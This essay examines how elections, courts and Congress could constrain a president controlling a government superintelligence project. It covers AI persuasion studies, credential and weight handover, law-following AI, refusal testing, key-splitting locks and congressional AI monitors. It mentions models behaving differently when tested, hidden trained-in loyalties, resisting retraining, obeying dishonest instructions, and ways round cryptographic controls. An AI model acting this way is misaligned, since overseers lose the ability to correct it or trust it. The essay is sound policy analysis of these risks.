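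Trump's response to the midterm results was mixed. A week before the vote, he promised to accept them "if they're honest elections" (Stanton, 2026, *Three ways Donald Trump appears primed to dispute midterm results*). Democrats had rehearsed dozens of ways he might undermine the election, such as seizing voting machines or falsely announcing a foreign attack. The day after the vote, Trump said he would accept the results (News From The States, 2026, *Trump accepts the blue tsunami*). Five days later, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (Schneid, 2026) described him as questioning the outcome, as he often had before.

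The Justice Department also sued over Alaska's Senate race, where the Republican senator Dan Sullivan shared the ballot with an independent of the same name. It argued that if the Democrat, Mary Peltola, won by fewer votes than the independent received, his votes might have changed the outcome. A judge dismissed the suit and the department planned to appeal, according to Hanson (2026), in *Democrats won Congress, but Alaska’s Senate race isn’t over yet*. Peltola won the seat.

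The winners won't take office until 3 January 2027. This handover is easier than a presidential one because Trump stays in the White House. Once it happens, Democrats will be able to investigate him, but they will be up to 32 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. The Constitution bars him from a third term, so voters may never vote on him again. They will next judge his party in November 2028.

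### How much AI could change between elections

AI capabilities can change a lot in two years. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

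If that rate held, growth over *m* months would be a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/3.6. The table compares that rate with METR's slower early 2025 estimate of one doubling every seven months.

| Period | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential election to inauguration | About 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| One federal election to the next | 24 | 6.7 | About 100-fold | About 11-fold |
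| A presidential term | 48 | 13.3 | About 10,000-fold | About 120-fold |

The best public models can now complete tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. A 100-fold increase would bring that to 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and a 10,000-fold increase to about 150 years.

These figures are extrapolations, and the gap between the last two columns shows how much they depend on the doubling time. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow the trend, while AI that improves itself could speed it up. Task length also doesn't measure political power, since an AI that can complete tasks 100 times longer doesn't give a president 100 times as many votes or soldiers.

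Still, voters could elect a president who has ordinary software, and that president could gain control of superintelligence before the next presidential election. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks superintelligence could arrive in less time than the gap between federal elections. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. Voters might then be able to punish a president for abusing superintelligence, but too late to prevent the abuse.

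### Finding out what the executive has done

Classification already keeps much of the executive's work from voters, who usually learn about secret programmes from leaks. Superintelligence could make leaks rarer by reading officials' messages and identifying who has been talking to reporters, and officials who knew this might never contact reporters in the first place.

Some protections for leaks are outside the executive's control. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused, by 6 votes to 3, to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The night before, Senator Mike Gravel had read parts of the papers aloud at a subcommittee hearing, and the Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. A senator today could do the same with a superintelligence project's files. But someone would first have to give the senator the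 files, as Daniel Ellsberg did after photocopying thousands of pages over many nights, and an AI monitoring system would probably detect such copying.

Even well-informed voters may not act on what they learn. In a 2020 study, the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some with undemocratic positions, and examined an election in Montana. They estimated that only about 3.5 per cent of voters would realistically punish a candidate for violating democratic principles, because most cared more about party or policy. That share can decide a close race, but voters' unhappiness with the economy threatens a president much more.

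### How well can AI persuade voters?

An executive could also try to change voters' minds. Rozenshtein expects AI to make it almost free to send each citizen a tailored message, but that would help the executive only if the messages persuaded people.

AI can be very persuasive once people agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who had studied the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters.

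The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to human writing speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and found them about as persuasive as true ones. An executive willing to lie would therefore lose little persuasive power by doing so, at least in a short conversation.

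When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. This fading would matter less to a government that could speak to voters in the last week of a campaign.

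People may be harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which AI argued for one of the two main candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI for roughly six minutes. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters only about 1.5 points towards him. The shift towards Harris is larger than the usual effect of a video advert. Across the experiments, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the result may not apply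 to a real campaign.

A government might gain more by using AI to get its supporters to vote, or to discourage its opponents from voting, than by using it to change opinions, because changing opinions may not be the best way to change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

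The most realistic test gives much less reason to worry. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

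The hidden arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden arguments shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21. Basic income rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the first group had encountered an argument about it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. By the end, 40 per cent still had not encountered one.

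An executive would find it hard to win over a country by quietly adjusting its chatbots, because people avoid political conversations and a chatbot that keeps starting them risks losing its users. A government has an advantage over a company, since people who claim benefits or file taxes through a state AI system can't easily switch to another. A small shift in votes could also be enough to change the result of a close election. Joe Biden's victory in 2020 depended on about 43,000 votes in three states.

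None of these experiments tested superintelligence, which might find more opportunities to persuade people or persuade them for longer. They also mostly tested one persuader at a time, while real voters hear from both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the models, whoever controls them can decide which positions they will argue for. If the executive had taken over the leading AI companies, its opponents might have to campaign with a model the executive controlled.

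### Casting and counting votes

The Constitution puts the states, not the president, in charge of American elections, although Congress can change the rules for congressional elections. More than 10,000 local offices keep the voter rolls, run polling places and count ballots. Their staff answer to state and local officials, many of them elected, so the president can't dismiss the staff or replace them with AI.

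A president also can't stay in office by cancelling an election. Congress sets the date by law, and under the Twentieth Amendment the president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not anyone has voted. If nobody had won by then, the Speaker of the House would normally be next in line to act as president, provided there was a House to elect a Speaker.

An executive would probably gain more by making voting harder or more frightening for its opponents. AI could compare voter rolls with thousands of other records and produce plausible challenges to millions of registrations, more than county staff could check before polling day. It could also use people's posts and purchases to predict how they would vote, which would weaken the secret ballot. Government agents could then visit likely opponents in a few important cities to intimidate them.

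Federal law makes it a crime for officials to bring "troops or armed men" to polling places except to repel armed enemies. The rule dates from 1865, and a government lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover drones. The Justice Department would also have to bring the charges, so a president could prevent a federal prosecution. State prosecutors are a better safeguard, because voter intimidation is also a crime under state law and a president can't pardon state crimes.

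Hacking the count would be easier for superintelligence than for today's attackers, but software can't change a paper record. About 98 per cent of American votes in 2024 left one. After the 2020 election, Georgia's officials counted some 5 million presidential ballots by hand and found the same winner as the machines had. But paper records protect a result only if someone checks them, and many states check only a small sample of ballots. Some states have weak checking procedures or none.

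The number of separate election offices makes it hard to steal votes everywhere at once, but an attacker might need to succeed in only a handful of counties. An executive could also leave the count alone, spread fabricated evidence of fraud, and use the confusion to demand that officials reject the result. A public hand count would be a good way to rebut that evidence, provided the ballots were still there. In January 2026, FBI agents with a search warrant took hundreds of boxes of 2020 election ballots from a county building in Georgia. That seizure came five years after the election, too late to affect it, but a similar one in November could stop a recount.

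### Elected leaders who dismantled checks

Most leaders who escape the voters' control do it without calling off elections. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, usually through laws, referendums and friendly courts. Bermeo found that this had become more common since the Cold War, while open coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer. She also found that the newer methods were easier to reverse.

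In a self-coup, a leader already in office suddenly seizes power. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that they had recorded 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four out of five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. A third of the attempts came in the most recent decade, and around 40 per cent of them aimed to undermine an election or keep the winner out of office. The list includes Trump's attempt to overturn his defeat in 2020.

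The success rate isn't the chance that a random president would succeed, because leaders mostly try when they expect to win, and those who sound out the army and learn it won't support them may never appear in the data. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a self-coup. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups by national leaders of every kind between 1950 and 2022 and found large discrepancies among existing lists. Chin and Wright add that self-coups are unusual in long-established democracies like the United States.

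By their account, most failed self-coups collapsed because military officers or members of the leader's own party turned against them. An executive with AI soldiers and officials would depend much less on officers, but it would still need legislators from its party to tolerate the coup.

Voters have sometimes reversed a slower takeover. President Mahinda Rajapaksa of Sri Lanka abolished presidential term limits in 2010 and removed the chief justice in 2013. He then called an early election for January 2015 and lost it to a former minister from his own government. He left office, though the new government accused him of having asked the army to help him stay, which he denied.

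In Poland, the Law and Justice party brought the constitutional court and public television under its control after 2015. In October 2023 the opposition won a majority in parliament on a turnout of about 74 per cent, and Law and Justice gave up power that December. Repairing the courts has been harder, because presidents allied with the party have blocked much of the necessary legislation.

The political scientist Javier Corrales argues in an ECPS interview, *Prof. Corrales*, that elections can remove leaders who are eroding democracy, even when they manipulate the rules. Removing them is much easier when they make bad decisions. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that didn't. Leaders in the surviving democracies had made critical errors, including major policy blunders, that cost them their positions, while leaders in the others had mostly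 avoided such errors or limited the damage.

Superintelligence might take away the advantage voters gain from leaders' mistakes. A president with an excellent adviser could avoid the needless election, the failed economic plan or the badly timed arrest that brought earlier leaders down. But presidents don't always take good advice, and an adviser that only tells them what they want to hear might lead them into worse mistakes.

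### Handing over the machines

An accurate vote count doesn't force the loser to leave office. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, opposition volunteers collected printed tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines and published them. The sheets showed that Edmundo González had won about two thirds of the vote. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory anyway, the armed forces backed him, and González fled to Spain.

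Control of nuclear weapons has so far passed between American presidents without much difficulty. On the morning of Biden's inauguration in January 2021, Trump left for Florida with a military aide and a briefcase for nuclear orders, while a second briefcase stayed in Washington. At noon the code that identified Trump stopped working and Biden's became valid. Trump didn't have to give anything back, because military staff control the system that checks the codes.

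Superintelligence would be much harder to hand over, because control of it would have at least three parts. One part is the credentials, meaning the passwords, hardware keys and administrator accounts that let people start, stop or change the system. The new president would need these, and the new staff would have to cancel every old credential, including any they didn't know about. An outgoing official who had kept one hidden account could use it to get back into the system months later.

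The model's weights raise a different problem because anyone with access can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The new administration could take over every data centre and still not know whether its predecessor had kept a copy. That copy would be less useful without the data centres, since running a million AI workers takes a huge number of chips, but a few running instances might be enough for hacking or blackmail. The outgoing administration could also delete the weights, leaving the new administration with the computers but not the model.

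The system's instructions may be the hardest part to transfer. New staff could replace the written instructions in minutes, but they couldn't easily see what earlier developers had trained the model to do. A model trained to obey a particular person might ignore a successor, even one who had every password. A model trained to obey "the president" would need a way to identify the president, and in a disputed election two people might both claim the office. If it got its information only from the project's staff, the outgoing president's appointees could tell it that their side had won.

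Testing for a hidden loyalty takes time and expertise, and a new president would have only about eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration. The previous administration would have hired the experts on the system. In 2020 the official who releases transition money and access to agencies waited until 23 November, almost three weeks after the election, before letting Biden's team begin. Congress has since changed the law so that a disputed result can't block this help for more than a few days. But until noon on 20 January, the outgoing president would still decide who could see a highly classified project and could still use the system.

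Superintelligence would also give a losing president more to fear from leaving office. Parties usually accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. A president who believed the other side would use superintelligence to win every future election might refuse to hand it over, even with no wish to rule for life. The challenger would have the same reason to fear leaving it with the president. Nuclear weapons have never created this problem because a president can't use them to win the next election.

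## Could the AI systems themselves refuse unconstitutional orders?

A president who lost an election and tried to keep control of superintelligence would need help shutting out the new administration, and the people asked might refuse. If AI had replaced those people, any refusal would have to come from the AI. Developers already train models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and could also train them to refuse orders to arrest legislators or ignore an election result.

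An AI system that refused an unconstitutional order would be doing what some South Korean officers did in 2024, when they declined to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly. It might do this better in some ways, because it has no pension to lose or family to threaten, and it could check an order against every relevant law before acting. But it would probably refuse only the kinds of orders its developers had trained it to refuse, whereas a human officer can refuse an order that nobody expected them to refuse.

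### Loyal, but only within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest proposal of this kind. It considers AI agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer as well as an expert, and compares two ways of making them loyal. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would cost its user more than it gained, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A law-following AI also serves its user, but refuses to break the law even if nobody would find out.

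Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and judgments as they are written, in ordinary language. They would train an agent to obey the law in general, look up what the law requires, and consult human lawyers in hard cases.

They are unsure exactly which laws the agent should follow, but they give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, and to basic tort law, which covers compensation for harm. It matters much more that a government agent never commits murder than that it never jaywalks. They give no figure for how certain the agent must be that an act is illegal. They write that it should be able to take some legal risk because the law is often unclear.

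An agent that refuses will not carry out an unconstitutional order or use illegal means to carry out a lawful one, but it does not fight its operators or lock them out. It also matters whether anyone else learns of the refusal. When Elliot Richardson resigned in 1973, the country knew within hours. An AI system that declined an order inside a classified project might alert nobody, and the president could try another system. Forethought suggests automatically flagging suspicious AI activity to a court or congressional committee, and the same mechanism could report refused orders.

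### Why government comes first

American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear. Officials also know that they may face a lawsuit or prison, a fear that AI agents don't have. In a fictional example from *Law-Following AI*, a president in 2032 orders the military's AI hacking agents to kill an election opponent, and they steer the opponent's self-driving campaign bus off a bridge.

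In a more ordinary example, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight, and a warden forges a doctor's note to stop it, to punish him for disrespect. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay. But he can't sue an AI warden, because that law applies only to a "person", and the state itself may be immune, so he may have nobody to hold responsible for the loss of his sight.

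More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. They disagreed about whether lawsuits could keep private companies' AI within the law. But *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that no AI agent get any government power until someone has verified that it will obey the law, even when told to break it. Congress could also declare that official acts by an unverified agent have no legal effect, or require government AI to run on chips that work only with certified agents.

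The law would have to treat AI agents as having duties of their own, though they could have few rights or none. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks to Spanish law for a precedent.

### Mistaken refusals

It is easy to build a system that refuses illegal orders, but much harder to build one that also obeys lawful ones. Suppose the government's AI receives a million orders a day, of which 100 are illegal. If it caught 95 per cent of the illegal orders and wrongly refused 1 per cent of the lawful ones, it would turn down 95 illegal orders and about 10,000 lawful ones. About 99 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes, and officials would soon demand a version that refused less. To limit mistaken refusals to about ten a day, it could refuse only one lawful order in 100,000.

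Participants at the Cambridge workshop pointed out that an autonomous weapon might wrongly refuse to attack a lawful target and so endanger the soldiers relying on it. American military law deals with a similar problem by letting soldiers assume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Developers could use the same standard for AI, but the AI would then follow illegal orders that were well disguised.

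Another way to limit mistakes is to forbid fewer acts. Forethought suggests that, at a minimum, government AI should not help undermine the constitutional order, but concedes that this is hard to assess.

### What the developers have written

In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" to shape the behaviour of its model Claude. The company wants Claude to refuse to take part in "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters (quoted in Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). This rule is broader than a ban on unconstitutional orders, because "illegitimate" covers more than "illegal" and so could include a power grab that broke no law.

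Anthropic explains the rule by comparing Claude to a soldier, but the rule may not cover the models that soldiers use, which is where it matters most. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access" models, and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. It told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri notes that the limits at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over "any lawful use" came from its contract, not from the constitution.

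OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says one reason for having a Spec is that the company does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". The Spec's 2025 edition set red lines against using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance, persecution or eroding participation in civic life. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October revision left the red lines unchanged.

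OpenAI puts more weight than Anthropic on following people's instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. The new Spec warns that a model which privately decides what society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The warning is sensible for a model with strange values, but it could also discourage a model from refusing a president's order because the order is illegitimate. The older rule that models must comply with applicable laws gives the model a firmer reason to refuse.

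Neither text binds a government. Each company wrote its own rules and can change them, as OpenAI did in October, and no court or legislature can make either company keep them. An executive that ran its own AI project could write different rules or none at all.

### Do models refuse in practice?

A lack of legal knowledge probably won't be the main obstacle. The workshop report says OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

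A model that can identify an order as wrong may still carry it out. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In some, participants could earn money by having another person or an AI model misreport a die roll. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out openly dishonest instructions. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it.

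Those experiments involved small sums of money and models that are now old, and nobody in them was trying to seize power. They are still good evidence against assuming that an AI system in an official's job will refuse as often as the official would have.

To test directly whether an AI system would refuse to help with a power grab, testers would need matched pairs of orders. The system might receive one order to send troops to a city at the governor's request, and another to send the same troops to stop a vote count. Testers would record how often it refused the second order and how often it wrongly refused the first. They would have to keep the orders secret, because a model can learn the answers to a published test during training. They would also need to test the version the government uses rather than the one sold to the public.

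Forethought thinks current ways of measuring an AI system's lawfulness and loyalty to the constitution are insufficient. Even a good score would be less reliable for a superintelligence than for today's models, because a very capable system might recognise a test and behave differently outside it.

### One order, three rules

Suppose a president orders AI-controlled drones to police demonstrations in a large city, and the Justice Department issues an opinion that the order is lawful. The city sues, a federal district judge forbids the deployment, and the government appeals. The judge's order stays in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it, so a human commander should ground the drones. An AI commander's response depends on the rule its developers gave it.

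If the AI systems' rule is to obey the president, the drones keep flying despite a court order to stop, and the judge has only a few officials left to threaten with contempt of court.

If the rule is to obey the latest court order, the drones land, and they take off again if a higher court suspends the judge's order. This is close to what the law requires of human officials. But it could let a single judge redirect every AI system in the government, and a president might look for a friendly judge to issue a newer order. *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for some election cases. The system should also follow the legally binding order, which may not be the most recent.

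If the systems must refuse an order until the dispute over it is resolved, the drones land as soon as the city sues and stay down until the last appeal ends. Anyone who can file a lawsuit could then stop a lawful operation for months. Waiting can also favor one side. If a court ordered the release of prisoners and the president appealed, a system that waited would keep them locked up.

The table tracks the drones through a hypothetical timeline in which an appeals court suspends the judge's order and the Supreme Court issues the final ruling on day 200.

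| Stage | Obey the president | Obey the latest court order | Refuse until the dispute is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–2: the president has given the order | Fly | Fly | Fly |
| Days 2–4: the city has sued | Fly | Fly | Grounded |
| Days 4–20: the judge has forbidden the flights and an appeal is pending | Fly | Grounded | Grounded |
| Days 20–200: an appeals court has suspended the judge's order | Fly | Fly | Grounded |
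| Total days flying | 200 | 184 | 2 |

If the Supreme Court finds the deployment unlawful, a system that follows the latest order will have allowed it for 184 days. A system that refuses until the Court rules will have blocked the deployment for 198 days, compared with 16 under the latest-order rule, if the Court finds it lawful. After a final ruling against the president, only a system trained to obey the president would keep flying the drones, and only if the president defied the ruling.

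O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss having the system predict what a court would decide. They would not let it count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to pardon it. Prediction could help when no court has ruled, although many legal rules that bind the executive never reach a court. It would be a poor guide in the drone case, because a system that expected the Supreme Court to side with the president might ignore the district judge's order while it was still in force.

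Obeying the binding court order seems the best default for AI systems, because the law already requires the same of people. For a few irreversible acts, such as destroying ballots, waiting for a final decision would be safer, because a wrongful delay would usually do less damage than a wrongful act.

### Changing the law, the facts or the model

The Justice Department's opinion may matter more than the drone case suggests, because most orders never reach a judge. The department's Office of Legal Counsel interprets the law for the executive branch. In 2002 it advised that the CIA's planned interrogation methods, including waterboarding, would not be torture under federal law. It later withdrew its main opinion on torture. In February 2025, President Trump ordered every executive branch employee to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. An AI system trained on the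 same principle would follow the law only as the president's lawyers interpreted it.

Congress could instead require AI systems to treat those opinions as one argument among several. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether that would intrude on the president's constitutional power to interpret the law for the executive branch. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably strengthens the president's claim that it would. Rozenshtein adds that a president could veto such a law or interpret it narrowly, and that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

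The executive could also lie to the system about the facts, saying that the demonstrators were armed foreign agents or that the judge had withdrawn her order. Officials can deceive human soldiers in the same way, so this is not a reason to prefer people. Courts could sign their orders digitally so the system could confirm them without trusting the president's staff. The system could also refuse to use force at home without an explanation it could check. In Seoul, officers delayed the special forces' helicopters because nobody would explain the flight.

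According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if someone describes the task as a simulation or test, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. This gives some protection against one kind of false story, but a system that gets all its information from a secret project can check very little of it.

The most serious objection is that the executive could retrain or replace the model. Either would take time, which can matter in a crisis. Abiri reports that the military kept using Claude in its strikes on Iran after Trump banned it, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. If Congress made it illegal to train government AI to ignore the law, law-following AIs working as engineers would refuse to do the retraining, and the president would have to find human engineers willing to do it.

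A president who had taken over the whole project would have a better chance of finding them, and could also keep a second, more obedient model in reserve. An existing executive order requires government AI to be ideologically neutral, and a president might call an unwelcome refusal ideological and order a correction.

Developers could train a model to resist retraining, but they have good reason not to, because such a model would be dangerous if its values turned out to be wrong. OpenAI wants its models to support correction and shutdown. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude should generally put appropriate human oversight ahead of its other aims during this period. A model's refusal can therefore only delay a determined executive, unless someone outside the project can prevent the retraining.

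### A veto that nobody elected

Even a refusal that worked would trouble people who think elected officials should make these decisions. Lawfare has published a critique of Anthropic's authority to write a constitution. Abiri objects that Anthropic's staff in San Francisco chose the values of a system that people use in dozens of countries. In 2023 the company helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a model, and the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment.

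O'Keefe and colleagues reasonably reply that a law-following AI takes its limits from laws passed by elected legislatures, not from a company's values. Courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean. A system that only declines orders also has less power than one that gives them, since the president can still ask a person to do what it refused to do.

That reply is weaker when no people are left who could do the job. If a model refuses an order, perhaps because of a single mistake in its training, the government could lose the use of a whole army rather than one officer. Some participants at the Cambridge workshop also worried that giving AI legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build it.

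Obeying the law may also be too weak a safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a law-following AI in an autocracy could monitor and report dissidents, because the law there might require it. Something similar could happen in a democracy whose leader takes control of the courts by passing laws. A rule against "illegitimate" power would let the AI refuse to help, but it would require the AI, or the company that trained it, to decide when an elected government had lost its legitimacy.

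Congress could write a short list of acts that government AI must never assist, such as stopping the legislature from meeting or interfering with a vote count. An elected body would then have set the limits, and the system would have less to judge for itself. Such a list would have covered President Yoon's order to drag legislators out of the Assembly, but not most of what happened in Hungary, where the government weakened the courts largely through new laws and constitutional amendments.

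## Which arrangements would give the other branches real power over the project?

An arrangement gives the other branches real power over the project only if it puts people, information, computing power or a veto outside the president's control and still works when the president resists. A duty to "consult" Congress fails this test because a president can ignore it without penalty. A list of acts that government AI must never assist does little to constrain a president who can order engineers to retrain the AI in secret, unless someone outside the executive can find out about the retraining and stop it.

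Congress also has much more power if the project must stop unless Congress votes to continue it, because the president then needs a majority in both chambers. If the project can continue by default, Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to stop it over a veto.

### Approval from more than one branch

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature could approve the project's top appointments and dismissals, and perhaps its most dangerous decisions. American law allows only part of this. The Senate can confirm officials, but in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Congress also can't reserve the right to approve individual decisions by a simple vote, because *Chadha* requires such votes to go to the president like any other bill.

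Congress could get much the same effect by legislating in advance. It could bar the project from training a model above a certain size, or from using one for policing, until Congress passes a new law allowing it. The president would want to sign that law, so the veto would no longer matter, and either chamber could block the step by not passing the law.

Giving the other branches real power over the project would cause delay, and sometimes deadlock. Congress can move fast when it agrees, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But disagreement in Congress left much of the government without funding for 43 days in late 2025, and a similar deadlock could leave a safe and useful model idle while China caught up.

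Judges could approve some uses instead, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already does for spying inside the United States. That court rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012. The agencies may have prepared their requests carefully, or judges who heard only the government's side may have found it hard to refuse. The Bush administration's warrantless spying is more worrying because the National Security Agency bypassed the court. It could do so because its equipment worked without a judge's approval.

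Cryptography could make judges' approval physically necessary to start a model. Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to split a key into pieces so that, for example, any four of six pieces recover it but three reveal nothing. Suppose engineers encrypted a model's weights, split the key this way, and gave three pieces to the executive and three to judges. Neither side could then start the model alone.

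A serious weakness of this lock is that once the staff have decrypted the weights, they can keep a copy and never ask for permission again. A stronger version would use chips that stop working unless enough key-holders renew their permission every week. Engineers would have to build this in before a president had a reason to object, and a president who had both the chips and a superintelligence might eventually find a way around it.

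### A board that can say no

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts the legal authority to stop a government project. The project would need the board's approval at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to argue that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

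One model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its members and the Senate confirms them. It has up to five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But this board can only make recommendations, so an AI board that could forbid a training run would be much more powerful.

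After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removals, a president could also probably dismiss its members at will. Trump had already dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse also uses as a model, in June 2025.

Careful drafting could recover some of the lost protection. Suppose two of the board's five members refuse to approve a model. If the law requires approval from four fifths of the serving members, the president can dismiss the two objectors and win approval from the other three. If it requires a fixed four votes, dismissing the objectors leaves the project one vote short until the Senate confirms a replacement. A court might still rule that no board may overrule the president on an executive matter, and a friendly Senate could confirm a loyalist within days.

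The Federal Election Commission shows how requiring a fixed number of votes can lead to deadlock. It needs four votes from its six members and has often split evenly. In 2025 it lost the ability to act at all after Trump dismissed one member and others left. When the commission can't act, people who break election law go unpunished. A deadlocked AI board would instead stop the project, which is better for the constitution but would put the board under enormous pressure during a crisis.

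A more basic problem is that the board would judge only technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately gives it no say in how AI is used strategically, partly so that it doesn't become too powerful, and leaves concentration of power outside the proposal's scope. A model that perfectly obeyed a president planning a coup might pass all four checkpoints.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, though a longer pause would need more senior approval. Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line stop it by pulling a cord. Letting staff halt training would restore some of the power to refuse that officials have today, as long as the project still employs people.

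### Computing power and experts for Congress

The other branches can't use a veto sensibly unless they understand what they are voting on. In *Liberty by Design* (2025), Jordan Fisher argues that Congress should have AI as strong as the executive's and as much total computing power. Fisher wants Congress's AI to read every input and output of the executive's AI, including its reasoning, minute by minute.

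A short story in the book shows how this might work. A president tells the FBI's AI to build a case against his political opponents, and it refuses because that would be illegal. He then falsely claims that a former rival is a terrorist, and a foreign government fabricates the evidence. This time the FBI's AI agrees to investigate. Congress's AI, which reads every request, flags this one as unusual though not illegal. A small group of senators reviews it and approves about $10,000 worth of computing to investigate further.

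In the story, a sealed AI checks the requests and passes only the few that look suspicious to humans in Congress. This is a clever answer to the usual objection to wider oversight, that hundreds of legislators would learn secrets and one of them might leak them. The staffing also looks manageable. If the executive's AI made 100 million decisions a day and the checker flagged one in 100,000, Congress would have 1,000 cases a day to review. At ten minutes each, that would keep about 21 people busy full time.

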